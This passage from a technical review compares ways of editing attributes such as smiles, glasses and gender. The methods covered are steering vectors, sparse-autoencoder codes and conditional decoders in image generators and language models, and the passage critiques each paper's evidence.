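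Adding the generated pictures to the training data raised the average F1 score of an action detector on DISFA from about 39 to 49 per cent. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real actions the detector finds. On two other collections, F1 rose by 20 and 4 per cent relative to the original scores. Kirchner and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from smaller training sets, that the same gain on DISFA would take about five times as much real data.

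The detector also relied less on correlations. When one action was present and another absent, it wrongly reported the absent one about 6.5 per cent of the time, down from 14 per cent. Giving rare actions more weight in training lowered the error rate only to about 12 per cent, so balance alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the generated pictures also added many new faces, and Kirchner and colleagues didn't train a detector on pictures made with plain vectors, so here too we don't know how much the cleaner vectors contributed.

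### Making all the directions perpendicular

Projection treats two traits unequally, because it bends one direction and leaves the other alone. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust all the directions together after the network has finished training. They start from the pattern vectors of *Navigating Neural Space*, which for CelebA's labels point the same way as mean-difference vectors. They then minimise

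$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \gamma\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2.$$

The rows of $C$ are the vectors, and $CC^\top$ contains their pairwise dot products. The second term is the sum of squared differences between $CC^\top$ and the identity matrix $I$, so it is zero when all the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ keeps each vector close to the attribute it should represent, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

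Sharing the correction distorts each vector less. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, projection turns one of them by 30 degrees, while an equal split turns each by 15.

In their main example, Erogullari and colleagues add a necktie to faces in a diffusion autoencoder. The original vector also added a moustache and glasses, while the adjusted one added the necktie with little other change. They show this result only in pictures and give no flip rate or identity score. The side effects are unsurprising given the label counts. In the CelebA-HQ test pictures that Preechakul and colleagues used, 7 per cent of the people wear a necktie and 36 per cent are male. If all the necktie wearers are men, a mean-difference vector for neckties contains 0.68 of the male vector.

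They did measure the effect on classification, using vectors for CelebA's 40 attributes in two image-recognition networks. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular and the average AUROC was only slightly lower. The change varied by attribute. "Pale skin" gained the most in one of the networks and "young" lost the most. When $\gamma$ was very large, the AUROC fell sharply because the vectors became perpendicular without representing their attributes.

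Erogullari and colleagues measured the side effects of removing a trait from a hair-colour classifier. They stamped a time on 40 per cent of the blond training pictures and 0.5 per cent of the others, so the network learned to use the stamp as a sign of blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the unstamped ones. Removing the stamp's original vector from the activations slightly improved accuracy on stamped pictures but clearly lowered it on clean ones. With the adjusted vector, the classifier did well on both.

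This test suits the method because a stamp and a box are related only by how often they appear together. Many facial attributes really are related. The vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were among the most similar in CelebA, and making them perpendicular takes some of the cheek and mouth movement out of the smile. CelebA also has separate labels for "goatee" and "no beard", though any edit that adds a goatee should also change "no beard". Erogullari and colleagues allow a different penalty for each pair of attributes, so a user can leave such pairs alone, but someone has to judge which attributes are really related.

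## Smile edits in the codes of sparse autoencoders

Conditioning and projection remove unwanted attributes from a vector in a latent space where most entries mix several attributes. A sparse autoencoder instead converts a network's activations into a much longer code with only a few non-zero entries. Researchers hope that each entry has one meaning. If one entry represented only smiling, a smile vector would need only that entry.

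### A long code with few active entries

An image autoencoder squeezes a picture into a shorter code. A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation $h$ from a network that someone has already trained, such as the text encoder of an image generator, and its code is longer than its input. *TEVI* (2026), a method for editing image embeddings, uses a common form of the encoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_E^\top (h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_E)\big)$$

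ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries. The decoder is linear, $\hat h = Wz + b$, and training minimises the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total size of the entries.

A code longer than its input could copy the input, but the limit on active entries prevents this. Each reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few columns of $W$, so training favours columns that help reconstruct many inputs, as a column for smiling would. But the loss has no term for meaning, so an entry may still respond to several unrelated things.

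### When editing the code is ordinary steering

Let $\delta$ be a fixed change to the code. As with the linear image decoder described earlier, adding $\alpha\delta$ changes the output by $\alpha W\delta$ whatever the starting code, so the edit is ordinary steering with the vector $v = W\delta$. Here, however, the output is an activation, which the nonlinear image generator then turns into a picture, so the smile can fit each face.

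Allowing $\delta$ only a few non-zero entries limits $v$ to combinations of the corresponding columns of $W$. Without that limit, $v$ can normally be any vector, even when the codes are sparse, because the code is usually many times longer than the activation and $W$ therefore has more than enough columns to combine.

The equivalence fails when the change depends on the code it starts from:

- Doubling an entry adds its current value, so the edit is strong where the entry is large and does nothing where it is zero.
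- Overwriting an entry with a value $c$ adds $c - z_i$. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) proposes edits of this kind for image prompts, including a swap of brown hair for blond.
- Clipping cuts off negative results. Subtracting 1 from an entry of 0.3 then lowers it by only 0.3. Applying TopK again after the edit can also switch off an unrelated entry.

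There is also a small difference even when $\delta$ is fixed. Decoding the edited code gives $\hat h + \alpha W\delta$, which includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, avoid this error by adding the decoded vector straight to the original activation:

$$h' = h + W(\lambda z_A)$$

$z_A$ is the whole code of a text that names the attribute, such as "smile", and $Wz_A$ is the reconstruction of that text's activation $h_A$, minus the constant $b$. If the reconstruction is accurate, the edit adds almost exactly $\lambda(h_A - b)$, which can be computed without a sparse autoencoder. Comparing the edit with adding that vector directly would show how much the sparse code contributes.

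### SAEdit: from "a person" to "a smiling person"

*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) does select entries. It works with T5-XXL, the text encoder that the image generators Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use. T5-XXL turns each token, a word or part of a word, into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then converts each embedding into 65,536 entries, of which about 300 are active. The researchers trained it on 12 million prompts and captions, without pictures.

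They find a smile direction in four steps:

1. Encode every token of "a person" and of "a smiling person". For each prompt, record the largest value that each entry reaches in any token, which gives two codes, $p$ and $q$.
2. Compute the ratio $R_i = q_i/(p_i + \epsilon)$ for every entry, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
3. Keep the entries whose ratio exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest one. They take their values from $q$, and all other entries become zero.
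4. Repeat this for 100 pairs of prompts written by GPT-5, and use singular value decomposition to find the direction $d$ that the 100 results share most strongly.

The ratio is much larger for entries that are off in the first prompt. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an entry that rises from 0 to 1 scores 100, while one that rises from 1 to 3 scores about 3. An entry that a smile should switch off scores zero and is left out of the vector, whereas a mean-difference vector lowers some entries and raises others.

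To edit a picture, Kamenetsky and colleagues add $\omega d$ to the code of a single token, such as "woman", decode the result, and run the generator again from the same starting noise. In a picture of a woman and a man, they could make the woman laugh and the man look old. During denoising, the strength $\omega$ starts near zero while the generator lays out the scene, then grows exponentially up to a cap as the details form.

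Because the decoder is linear, this is equivalent to replacing the token's embedding with its reconstruction and adding a multiple of one fixed vector, $Wd$. The sparse autoencoder matters for choosing the vector, but one could then compute $Wd$ once and discard the autoencoder.

#### How well the edits worked

Kamenetsky and colleagues generated 63 portraits from 21 prompts and applied six edits to each portrait of a woman and eight to each portrait of a man, for a total of 432 edits, each at three to five strengths. To measure attribute change, they used a vision-language model to score how well the edited picture matched a description such as "a smiling woman", then subtracted the unedited picture's score. They measured preservation with LPIPS over the whole image. They plot the two measures against each other without listing values, and SAEdit has the best trade-off in the plot.

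They also showed people pairs of results from SAEdit and a rival method. The table gives the share of comparisons that SAEdit won:

| Rival | Preservation | Attribute change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Kontext, varying the guidance strength | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, varying the wording | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concept Sliders | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |

Flux Kontext follows written editing instructions, Concept Sliders trains a small add-on for each attribute, and FluxSpace changes the generator's activations without training. The study collected 390 responses. If these were split evenly among the four competing methods, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 59 and 60 per cent wins on preservation could be due to chance.

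The sparse code only partly explains the clean edits. When Kamenetsky and colleagues made a woman look angry without the gradual schedule, her hair colour, necklace and dress also changed slightly. Using the schedule restored them. An ordinary vector with the same schedule might work equally well, but they compared their method with a plain direction in the embedding space only through example pictures.

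Sparsity also didn't separate every pair of correlated traits. Adding a beard to an image of a woman turned her into a man. Similarly, a moustache vector from CelebA includes a large share of the male vector. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the generator links beards and maleness too closely. They improved some edits by removing entries from the vector by hand, so the automatic selection evidently includes some irrelevant ones.

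They give no face-recognition score, but Ye and colleagues do for a related method of their own. After smile edits, their method averaged an ArcFace similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for a method that trains a separate direction for each attribute and 0.50 for Concept Sliders.

#### A second test, against a plain average

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) tested SAEdit against a simpler method that needs no training. A language model writes 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute, such as a person with a smiling or a neutral expression. For each side of the pairs, the method averages the T5 embeddings of the words that express the attribute. It then subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one. The language model also picks the token to edit, and an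 automatic search finds a usable range of strengths.

Both methods ran on Flux, with 198 prompts in all. Higher numbers mean more of the intended change. The distance from the unedited picture comes from DreamSim, a network trained on human judgements of similarity:

| Type of edit | SAEdit: change | SAEdit: distance | Plain average: change | Plain average: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (smile, age, rust, wetness) | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
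| Whole scene (season, crowds and similar) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Style (cartoon, anime and similar) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

SAEdit's small distances for style edits mean little, because it barely changed the style. On local edits, it changed the attribute three quarters as much as the plain average did, at a little over half the distance, so neither method is clearly better there. The test didn't compare the methods at equal attribute change. Ekin and Gandelsman also had a language model write prompt pairs for the attributes missing from SAEdit's published examples, and these pairs may not have suited SAEdit.

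The choice of token strongly affected the plain average. Editing only the first token of the prompt cut the overall change from 0.38 to 0.15. Editing every token raised it to 0.44 but also increased the distance from 0.20 to 0.34.

### Choosing entries with classifiers in a language model

SAEdit picks entries by comparing prompts, whereas He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, picked them with labelled examples and then trained the vector. They used existing sparse autoencoders for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each entry, they divided the variance between the two classes by the variance within them, which ranks entries much as $d'$ would, and kept the top 128. They then trained 50 linear classifiers on random samples of the data and used the average weights to narrow the selection further.

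The vector $v$ starts as the mean difference between the classes, restricted to the chosen entries. Training adjusts it to minimise

$$\|z + v - \mu_+\|^2 - \|z + v - \mu_-\|^2 + L_{\text{LM}} + \beta\|v\|_1,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average codes of the two classes, $L_{\text{LM}}$ penalises text that the language model finds unlikely, and the last term favours small entries. When we expand the two squared distances, the terms in $\|z+v\|^2$ cancel and leave

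$$-2\,(z + v)\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-) + \text{constant}.$$

This part has no minimum, so it keeps pushing $v$ along the mean difference, past the target class, and the fluency term is needed to limit it. Consistent with this, when He and colleagues removed the fluency term, 43 per cent of the outputs on the sentiment task were incoherent or irrelevant, compared with 13 per cent for the full method.

The three tasks were to turn negative film reviews positive, left-leaning political text right-leaning, and true answers false. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output showed the intended attribute. The four baselines were a mean-difference vector, two methods based on principal components, and one that shifts the model's attention heads along directions found by probes. The table compares SAE-SSV with the best baseline in each case:

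| Model | Sentiment | Politics | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 63% vs 46% | 61% vs 45% | 34% vs 31% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 53% vs 41% | 61% vs 45% | 32% vs 25% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 49% vs 42% | 55% vs 39% | 27% vs 21% |

SAE-SSV also reduced vocabulary variety less than the baselines did, and slightly increased it on sentiment and politics. It was less reliable on new data. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, false answers rose from 32 to 49 per cent, but incoherent or irrelevant answers rose from 10 to 41 per cent.

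These results don't isolate the benefit of the sparse code. The decoder is linear, so the trained edit amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and none of the baselines trains a vector with a fluency penalty. The natural comparison would be a vector trained directly on the activations with the same loss. He and colleagues did test their own vector without training, and it succeeded only 14 per cent of the time. But they scaled it to length one, whereas the trained vector's ten largest entries alone give it a length of at least about 9, so some of the gain may come from adding a longer vector.

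Many of the chosen entries fit their task. For example, the largest entry in the sentiment vector for Llama is labelled "Negative sentiments towards characters in movies", and its weight is negative, as it should be. Others are puzzling, such as an entry in the vector for false answers labelled as references to "dental health and the importance of maintaining a smile". The automatic labels may be wrong, or the entries may respond to accidental features of the training data.

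An entry that detects an attribute may also have little influence on the output, as with the probes discussed earlier. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish entries that mainly capture patterns in the input from those that affect the output, and argue that steering works well when the entries selected are of the second kind. SAEdit and SAE-SSV both choose entries by how they respond to text, although SAE-SSV's training can then change the entries' weights according to their effect on the output.

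Evidence from other language-model studies is mixed. *AxBench* found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2026) uses the sparse code as a filter instead. The method amplifies the entries that best distinguish the two classes, then computes a mean-difference or classifier vector from the reconstructed activations. This raised success rates by 4 to 16 per cent across six concepts.

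### Two smile vectors almost at right angles

Ekin and Gandelsman also compared their vectors with SAEdit's and found a cosine similarity of 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so the two smile vectors are hardly more alike than random ones. Ekin and Gandelsman conclude that there are several valid ways to construct a steering vector for one concept.

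The plain average subtracts the words for a neutral expression from those for a smile, while SAEdit only adds entries and collects them from every word in the prompt. Despite these differences, one might expect two vectors that both produce smiles to point in roughly the same direction.

They don't have to. Suppose the generator draws a broader smile as the sum of two code entries rises. Then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ add equally broad smiles, although they are perpendicular, and the shortest route to a smile is along $(1, 1)$. With thousands of entries, the overlap can be much smaller. Let two vectors of length one share a smile component $s$ and otherwise be unrelated:

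$$v_1 = s + a, \qquad v_2 = s + b, \qquad v_1 \cdot v_2 = \|s\|^2$$

A cosine of 0.03 then corresponds to a shared component of length $\sqrt{0.03} \approx 0.17$. If the generator responds strongly to $s$, both vectors will add a smile, and the rest of each vector will determine its side effects.

That remainder could be harmless if the generator ignores it. Venkatesh and Kurapath explain interchangeable vectors in language models this way, but their measurements suggest that the models often don't ignore it. They added a second vector to the steering vector, perpendicular to it and equally long, and measured how much this changed the model's scores for the next word. The change was between 54 and 105 per cent as large as the one the steering vector had caused. Ratings of a single trait can thus stay nearly the same while the output changes considerably. Two smile vectors could similarly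 produce equal smiles but different hair or lighting.

Each vector is therefore one smile direction for this text encoder and generator, but adding smiles successfully doesn't show that it is the only direction in which the network represents smiling. The evidence that the two vectors work equally well is also weak, because the comparison covers only two attributes and the published scores combine smiles with age, rust and wetness. Ekin and Gandelsman don't say in which space they computed the cosine. SAEdit's vector has 65,536 entries and must be decoded before it can be compared with a 4,096-entry embedding. Applying both vectors to the same faces, at strengths that produce equal smiles, would show whether they are interchangeable or whether one changes less of the rest of the image.

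## Giving the decoder the label in place of adding a vector

A smile vector becomes unnecessary if the decoder receives the smile as a separate input. The encoder then produces a code $z = e(x)$ that leaves the smile out, and the decoder combines it with a label $c$, which is 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a solemn one:

$$\hat x = d(e(x),\, c), \qquad x' = d(e(x),\, c')$$

During training, the decoder gets each photograph's true label $c$ and learns to reconstruct the photograph. To edit a photograph later, we keep its code and give the decoder the label $c'$ we want.

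Steering vectors work best when the codes of the two classes lie far apart, but when the decoder is given the label, both classes should have the same distribution of codes. Even the best classifier should then only be able to guess whether a code came from a smiling or a solemn face. Equal averages aren't enough, because a nonlinear classifier could still use a difference in spread or shape.

The code has to leave out the smile, because otherwise the decoder can reconstruct the photograph without using the label, and changing the label later has no effect. Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Information Factorization* by requesting solemn versions of smiling faces from two models. An independent classifier classified 98 per cent of the results as solemn when the model had been trained to remove the smile from the code, but only 22 per cent for an earlier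 model without this training. Both models reconstructed photographs equally well.

The method is still closely related to the offset edit. Together, $z$ and $c$ form a longer code whose last entry separates the classes perfectly, and changing the label from 0 to 1 adds the fixed vector $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$. A face that already smiles has the label 1, so requesting a smile just reconstructs the face. This avoids the conflict in Rodatz and colleagues' linear edit, which shifts a face even if it already smiles.

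### Three early versions

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, removed attributes from the code with an adversary. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the label from the code, while the encoder and decoder learn to minimise

$$\|x - d(e(x), c)\|^2 - \lambda \log P(1 - c \mid e(x)),$$

where $P(1 - c \mid e(x))$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong label. A large $\lambda$ makes the pictures blurry, and a small one leaves the smile in the code. Lample and colleagues started at zero and raised $\lambda$ to only 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps. Without this slow start, the adversary disturbed the encoder too much.

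The training labels are all 0 or 1, but the trained decoder also accepts values in between, so a user can adjust the strength of an attribute. When Lample and colleagues switched smiles on or off, human raters saw the intended expression in 97 per cent of the pictures. However, they took 31 per cent of the edited pictures for real photographs, compared with 75 per cent of unedited reconstructions and 87 per cent of actual photographs. Lample and colleagues didn't measure whether the edits preserved a person's identity, because they had noticed no problem with this.

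A yes-or-no label doesn't specify whether a smile should be faint or broad, or whether glasses should have dark lenses. Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, therefore gave each attribute two numbers, separate from the rest of the code. In the plane formed by these two numbers, their conditional subspace autoencoder places faces without glasses close to the origin and spreads faces with glasses around the point (3, 3). Different points in the plane produce different frames and sunglasses, or smiles with and without visible teeth, whereas a single steering vector can only move a face's code along one line.

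Klys and colleagues also tested a mean-difference vector in a plain VAE. The table shows how often a classifier found the requested attribute after the edit:

| Method | Facial expression | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 19% | 25% | 50% |
| Label given to the decoder | 63% | 96% | 89% |
| Label, with an adversary on the code | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| Two numbers per attribute | 76% | 99.6% | 98% |

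The vector performed poorly here, but Klys and colleagues tried it only at a strength of 1. The gap was much smaller in a second test, which compared the edited faces with real photographs of the same people showing the target expression. The pixel error was 91.2 with no edit, 75.9 with the vector, 74.3 with the label and 71.1 with two numbers per attribute. For the two-number method, Klys and colleagues chose the points in the plane that gave the lowest error on validation images, but they did not tune the vector's strength.

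The adversary made almost no difference in this comparison, though it was essential for Creswell and colleagues. One possible reason is the VAE's KL term, which penalises storing anything in the code that the label already supplies. Creswell and colleagues had cut the term's weight to 0.005 to get good reconstructions. The low weight can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller version of their model did not use the label even at a weight of 0.2.

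Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection*, which first appeared in 2019, did without an adversary. For a single attribute with labels $-1$ and $+1$, their method learns a direction $m$ of length one by adding two terms to the reconstruction loss:

$$(m \cdot z - c)^2 + \|z - c\,m\|^2$$

The first term makes the position along $m$ equal the label. The second penalises everything else in the code, so the rest should keep only what reconstruction needs. The edit then overwrites the position along $m$:

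$$z' = z + (c' - m \cdot z)\,m$$

The direction is the same for every face, but the distance depends on the face's current expression. If every solemn face lay exactly at $-1$, adding a smile would always mean adding $2m$, an ordinary steering vector. The classes are therefore separable along $m$, and only the rest of the code should contain no information about the smile. The penalty doesn't guarantee this, because information about raised cheeks might help reconstruction enough to stay there.

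Li and colleagues trained one model on all 40 CelebA attributes and compared it with Fader Networks and AttGAN, which uses a classifier on the edited pictures. Their model produced an open mouth without a smile in 66 per cent of attempts, compared with 11 per cent for Fader Networks and 29 per cent for AttGAN. But its pictures were the least realistic by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of edited and real images. Lower scores are better, and their model scored 35.0, Fader Networks 26.3 and AttGAN 7.3. AttGAN scores better when it fails to edit a picture, because an unchanged face looks real. Fader Networks work best with one attribute at a time, so training on 40 put them at a disadvantage.

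### Erasing gender from text representations

Concept erasure removes an attribute from a network's representations, usually for fairness, for example to stop a system that sorts job applications from using gender. Linear methods project out the directions that carry the attribute. Some provably prevent any linear classifier from recovering it, but a nonlinear classifier may still do so. Nonlinear methods remove more of the attribute but offer weaker guarantees.

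Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, which appeared in October, use a conditional autoencoder for both erasure and editing. Its inputs are representations from finished language models, which stay frozen. The encoder compresses each representation $x$ into 512 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs it from these numbers and the label. The loss has two terms:

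$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z, c)$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures whether examples with the same label tend to have more similar codes than examples with different labels. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if code and label are independent. It replaces the discriminator, so training is not adversarial.

To test erasure, Simai and colleagues used the same biographies as Singh and colleagues. On BERT representations, new classifiers recognised gender from the codes with about 56 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.7 per cent for always answering "male". They still recognised the profession 74 per cent of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56 or 61 per cent, depending on the version, for the leading rival method, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost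 of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026).

The independence is only approximate. Simai and colleagues erased the writer's dialect from codes for tweets. A statistical test on 1,000 examples never detected any remaining dependence, but with 5,000 examples it detected some in more than half of the trials.

### What the theorem guarantees

Simai and colleagues treat each representation as $X = f(U, C)$, where $C$ is the gender and $U$ is everything else. They assume that $f$ never maps two different pairs to the same representation, and that $U$ and $C$ are independent. If the decoder reconstructs $X$ perfectly from the code $Z$ and the label, and $Z$ is independent of $C$, then the code keeps all the information in $U$:

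$$I(X; Z) = H(X \mid C) = H(U)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable, and $I$ is the number of bits that two variables share. Because the encoder computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, we can write

$$I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C).$$

The first term is zero because $Z$ and $C$ are independent. The last term is zero because reconstruction is perfect, which means $Z$ and $C$ together determine $X$. The remaining term, $H(X \mid C)$, equals $H(U)$ because $X$ and $U$ determine each other once the gender is known. This is the most information about $X$ that a code independent of gender can contain.

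Keeping all the information doesn't ensure a correct edit, because an edit can still swap Anna and Maria, as it could under Rodatz and colleagues' laws. If the two appear equally often, the encoder can give solemn Anna and smiling Maria the code 0, and solemn Maria and smiling Anna the code 1. The code then doesn't show whether the person is smiling, and reconstruction is perfect, but changing the label turns Anna into Maria and Maria into Anna.

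Simai and colleagues exclude such swaps with a second assumption, that no rearrangement of the values of $U$ leaves their probabilities unchanged. This holds if all the values have different probabilities. The assumption fails for every continuous distribution, although they call it mild. For example, flipping the sign of a standard Gaussian variable leaves its distribution unchanged.

Independence of $U$ and $C$ is also a strong assumption. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, changing the label turns the distribution of one class exactly into that of the other. In CelebA, adding smiles would then have to change some people's gender too, as it would with an ideal discriminator in Rodatz and colleagues' method. Balancing the training data is therefore still useful.

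Simai and colleagues tested the effect of dependence between $U$ and $C$ in a simulation where they knew the correct result of every edit. When $U$ and $C$ were independent, the average squared error was 0.011, compared with 1.53 for no edit. The error rose to 0.056 at moderate dependence and to 0.206 when $U$ fully determined $C$. A classifier judged every edit successful, so the conversion rate can be perfect even as the error grows.

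The simulation used Gaussian variables for $U$, which violate the theorem's second assumption, so the theorem can't explain why the edits were almost correct. Neural networks probably tend to learn the simpler solution, in which similar inputs from both classes get similar codes.

### A close result against the mean-difference vector

Simai and colleagues converted gender by decoding each biography's code with the opposite label. A classifier trained on the original representations then predicted the new gender in at least 99.45 per cent of cases, in both directions and for all three language models. With the original label, the squared reconstruction errors were 0.0058 for BERT, 0.0014 for DeepSeek and 0.0643 for Llama. These errors can be compared between models only if the representations have the same scale.

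A constant vector did nearly as well. For conversions from female to male, the table gives the share converted, followed by the accuracy of a profession classifier that had also trained on the original representations:

| Model | Mean-difference vector | Matching mean and covariance | Label given to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.97% / 78.2% | 99.86% / 74.0% | 99.92% / 78.2% |
| DeepSeek | 99.94% / 84.2% | 99.84% / 78.1% | 99.98% / 83.7% |
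| Llama | 99.56% / 82.3% | 99.85% / 77.1% | 99.99% / 81.8% |

The decoder's main advantage in this test was a slightly smaller gap between men and women in how well the classifier recognised their professions.

Simai and colleagues decoded all the BERT codes with the same label and trained a new profession classifier on the results. It was right 80 per cent of the time, which is puzzling because classifiers reached only 74 per cent on the strongly erased codes and the decoder can't add information about the profession. Perhaps the conversion test used weaker erasure, or the classifiers missed some of the information in the codes.

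Generating text required a change to the method. When Simai and colleagues replaced the internal state of the language model Qwen2.5-7B at every word, reconstruction errors accumulated and the text became unusable. Its perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. They therefore kept the original state $h$ and added only the difference between two decodings:

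$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\big]$$

The difference acts as a steering vector that depends on the input, with $\beta$ as its strength. If the decoder only added a fixed contribution for each label, the difference would be constant and the method would reduce to ordinary steering. Measuring how much the difference varies between inputs would show what the nonlinear decoder contributes.

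Giving the decoder the label had a modest advantage in a test on toxic prompts. Simai and colleagues compared methods at settings where the text stayed equally close to the prompt's topic. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 when the decoder received the label, at a perplexity of 3.81, and to 0.095 with the mean-difference vector, at a perplexity of 3.74. Matching the covariance as well as the mean gave a toxicity score of 0.078 and a perplexity of 3.94.

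When they steered gender in Llama-2-7B, another fixed vector did about as well as the decoder. The vector made the model favour words of the target gender in 92.6 per cent of cases, at a perplexity of 2.36. The decoder did so in 89.5 per cent of cases at a perplexity of 2.46, or 94.8 per cent at 2.65 with a higher $\beta$.

### A network in place of face directions

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) edit faces with a network instead of a vector in *AttDiff-GAN*, but they don't remove the attribute from the code. They start from Preechakul and colleagues' diffusion autoencoder and argue that its attribute directions cause side effects because the directions are often not perpendicular. Their editing network sits inside the encoder and changes its intermediate features to suit the target label. The network also receives a style code, computed from random noise or from a photograph of another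 person, so the same label can give different results.

The denoising network and most of the encoder stay frozen. A discriminator compares edited features with those of real faces, so training doesn't have to run the slow denoising process. Other loss terms require that the network restore the original features and that the new code show the target attribute.

The table compares the share of successful edits, judged by a classifier, with that of the diffusion autoencoder's directions:

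| Edit | Directions | AttDiff-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Add a smile | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| Remove a smile | 90.9% | 97.4% |
| Make younger | 78.6% | 96.4% |
| Make older | 92.2% | 86.6% |
| Make male | 96.8% | 100% |
| Make female | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Average | 91.6% | 96.6% |

The average FID also improved, from 34.1 to 28.0. The directions did better only at making people older, and in the example pictures they also added glasses. If the classifier associates glasses with age, this side effect may have raised the directions' score.

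These results don't show that AttDiff-GAN preserves the rest of the face better, because Huang and colleagues judge this from pictures and report no identity or attribute-dependency scores. The success rate of a direction also depends on its strength, so a fair comparison would match the methods on how much they change the rest of the face. Including directions made perpendicular by projection would test whether the angles between directions cause the side effects.

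The same team's *LatRef-Diff* (2026) also replaces directions with a network, but it uses a mean-difference vector to train that network. To remove glasses from a training face, the method first swaps the eye region with that of someone without glasses and records the change $d_m$ in the encoder's features. It then rescales this change to match the mean-difference vector $d_s$:

$$d_t = \frac{\|d_s\|^2}{d_m \cdot d_s}\,d_m$$

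The part of $d_t$ that lies along $d_s$ equals $d_s$, but its direction suits the individual face. The network learns to put the glasses back after this edit has roughly removed them. The trained model's average success rate on the same six edits was 97.0 per cent.

### Choosing between a vector and a label

Once the codes exist, computing a mean-difference vector for a new attribute takes almost no computation, whereas Fader Networks require retraining the whole autoencoder. The later methods take less computation to add to a finished model. Simai and colleagues' autoencoder took about nine minutes to train on the BERT biographies on one high-end graphics processor. Training AttDiff-GAN takes 60 passes through its training images, and each edit takes 4.8 seconds instead of 3.3. It also has 727 million parameters, compared with 168 million for the diffusion autoencoder.

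Both approaches allow gradual edits, through $\alpha$ for a vector and through intermediate labels or $\beta$ for a conditional decoder. Conditional models are clearly better at producing variety. With a single glasses vector, a user can't choose between sunglasses and reading glasses. Using separate vectors would require someone to label each kind, whereas Klys and colleagues' model learns the different styles from a single yes-or-no label.

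A fixed vector gives better evidence of how a trained model represents an attribute than a conditional decoder does. When a conditional edit works, the new decoder may have learned to produce the attribute in a way the original network never used. The mean-difference vector comes directly from the original representations. It performs about as well as the conditional decoder, which suggests that, in the three language models, a constant shift accounts for most of what the classifiers use to recognise gender.
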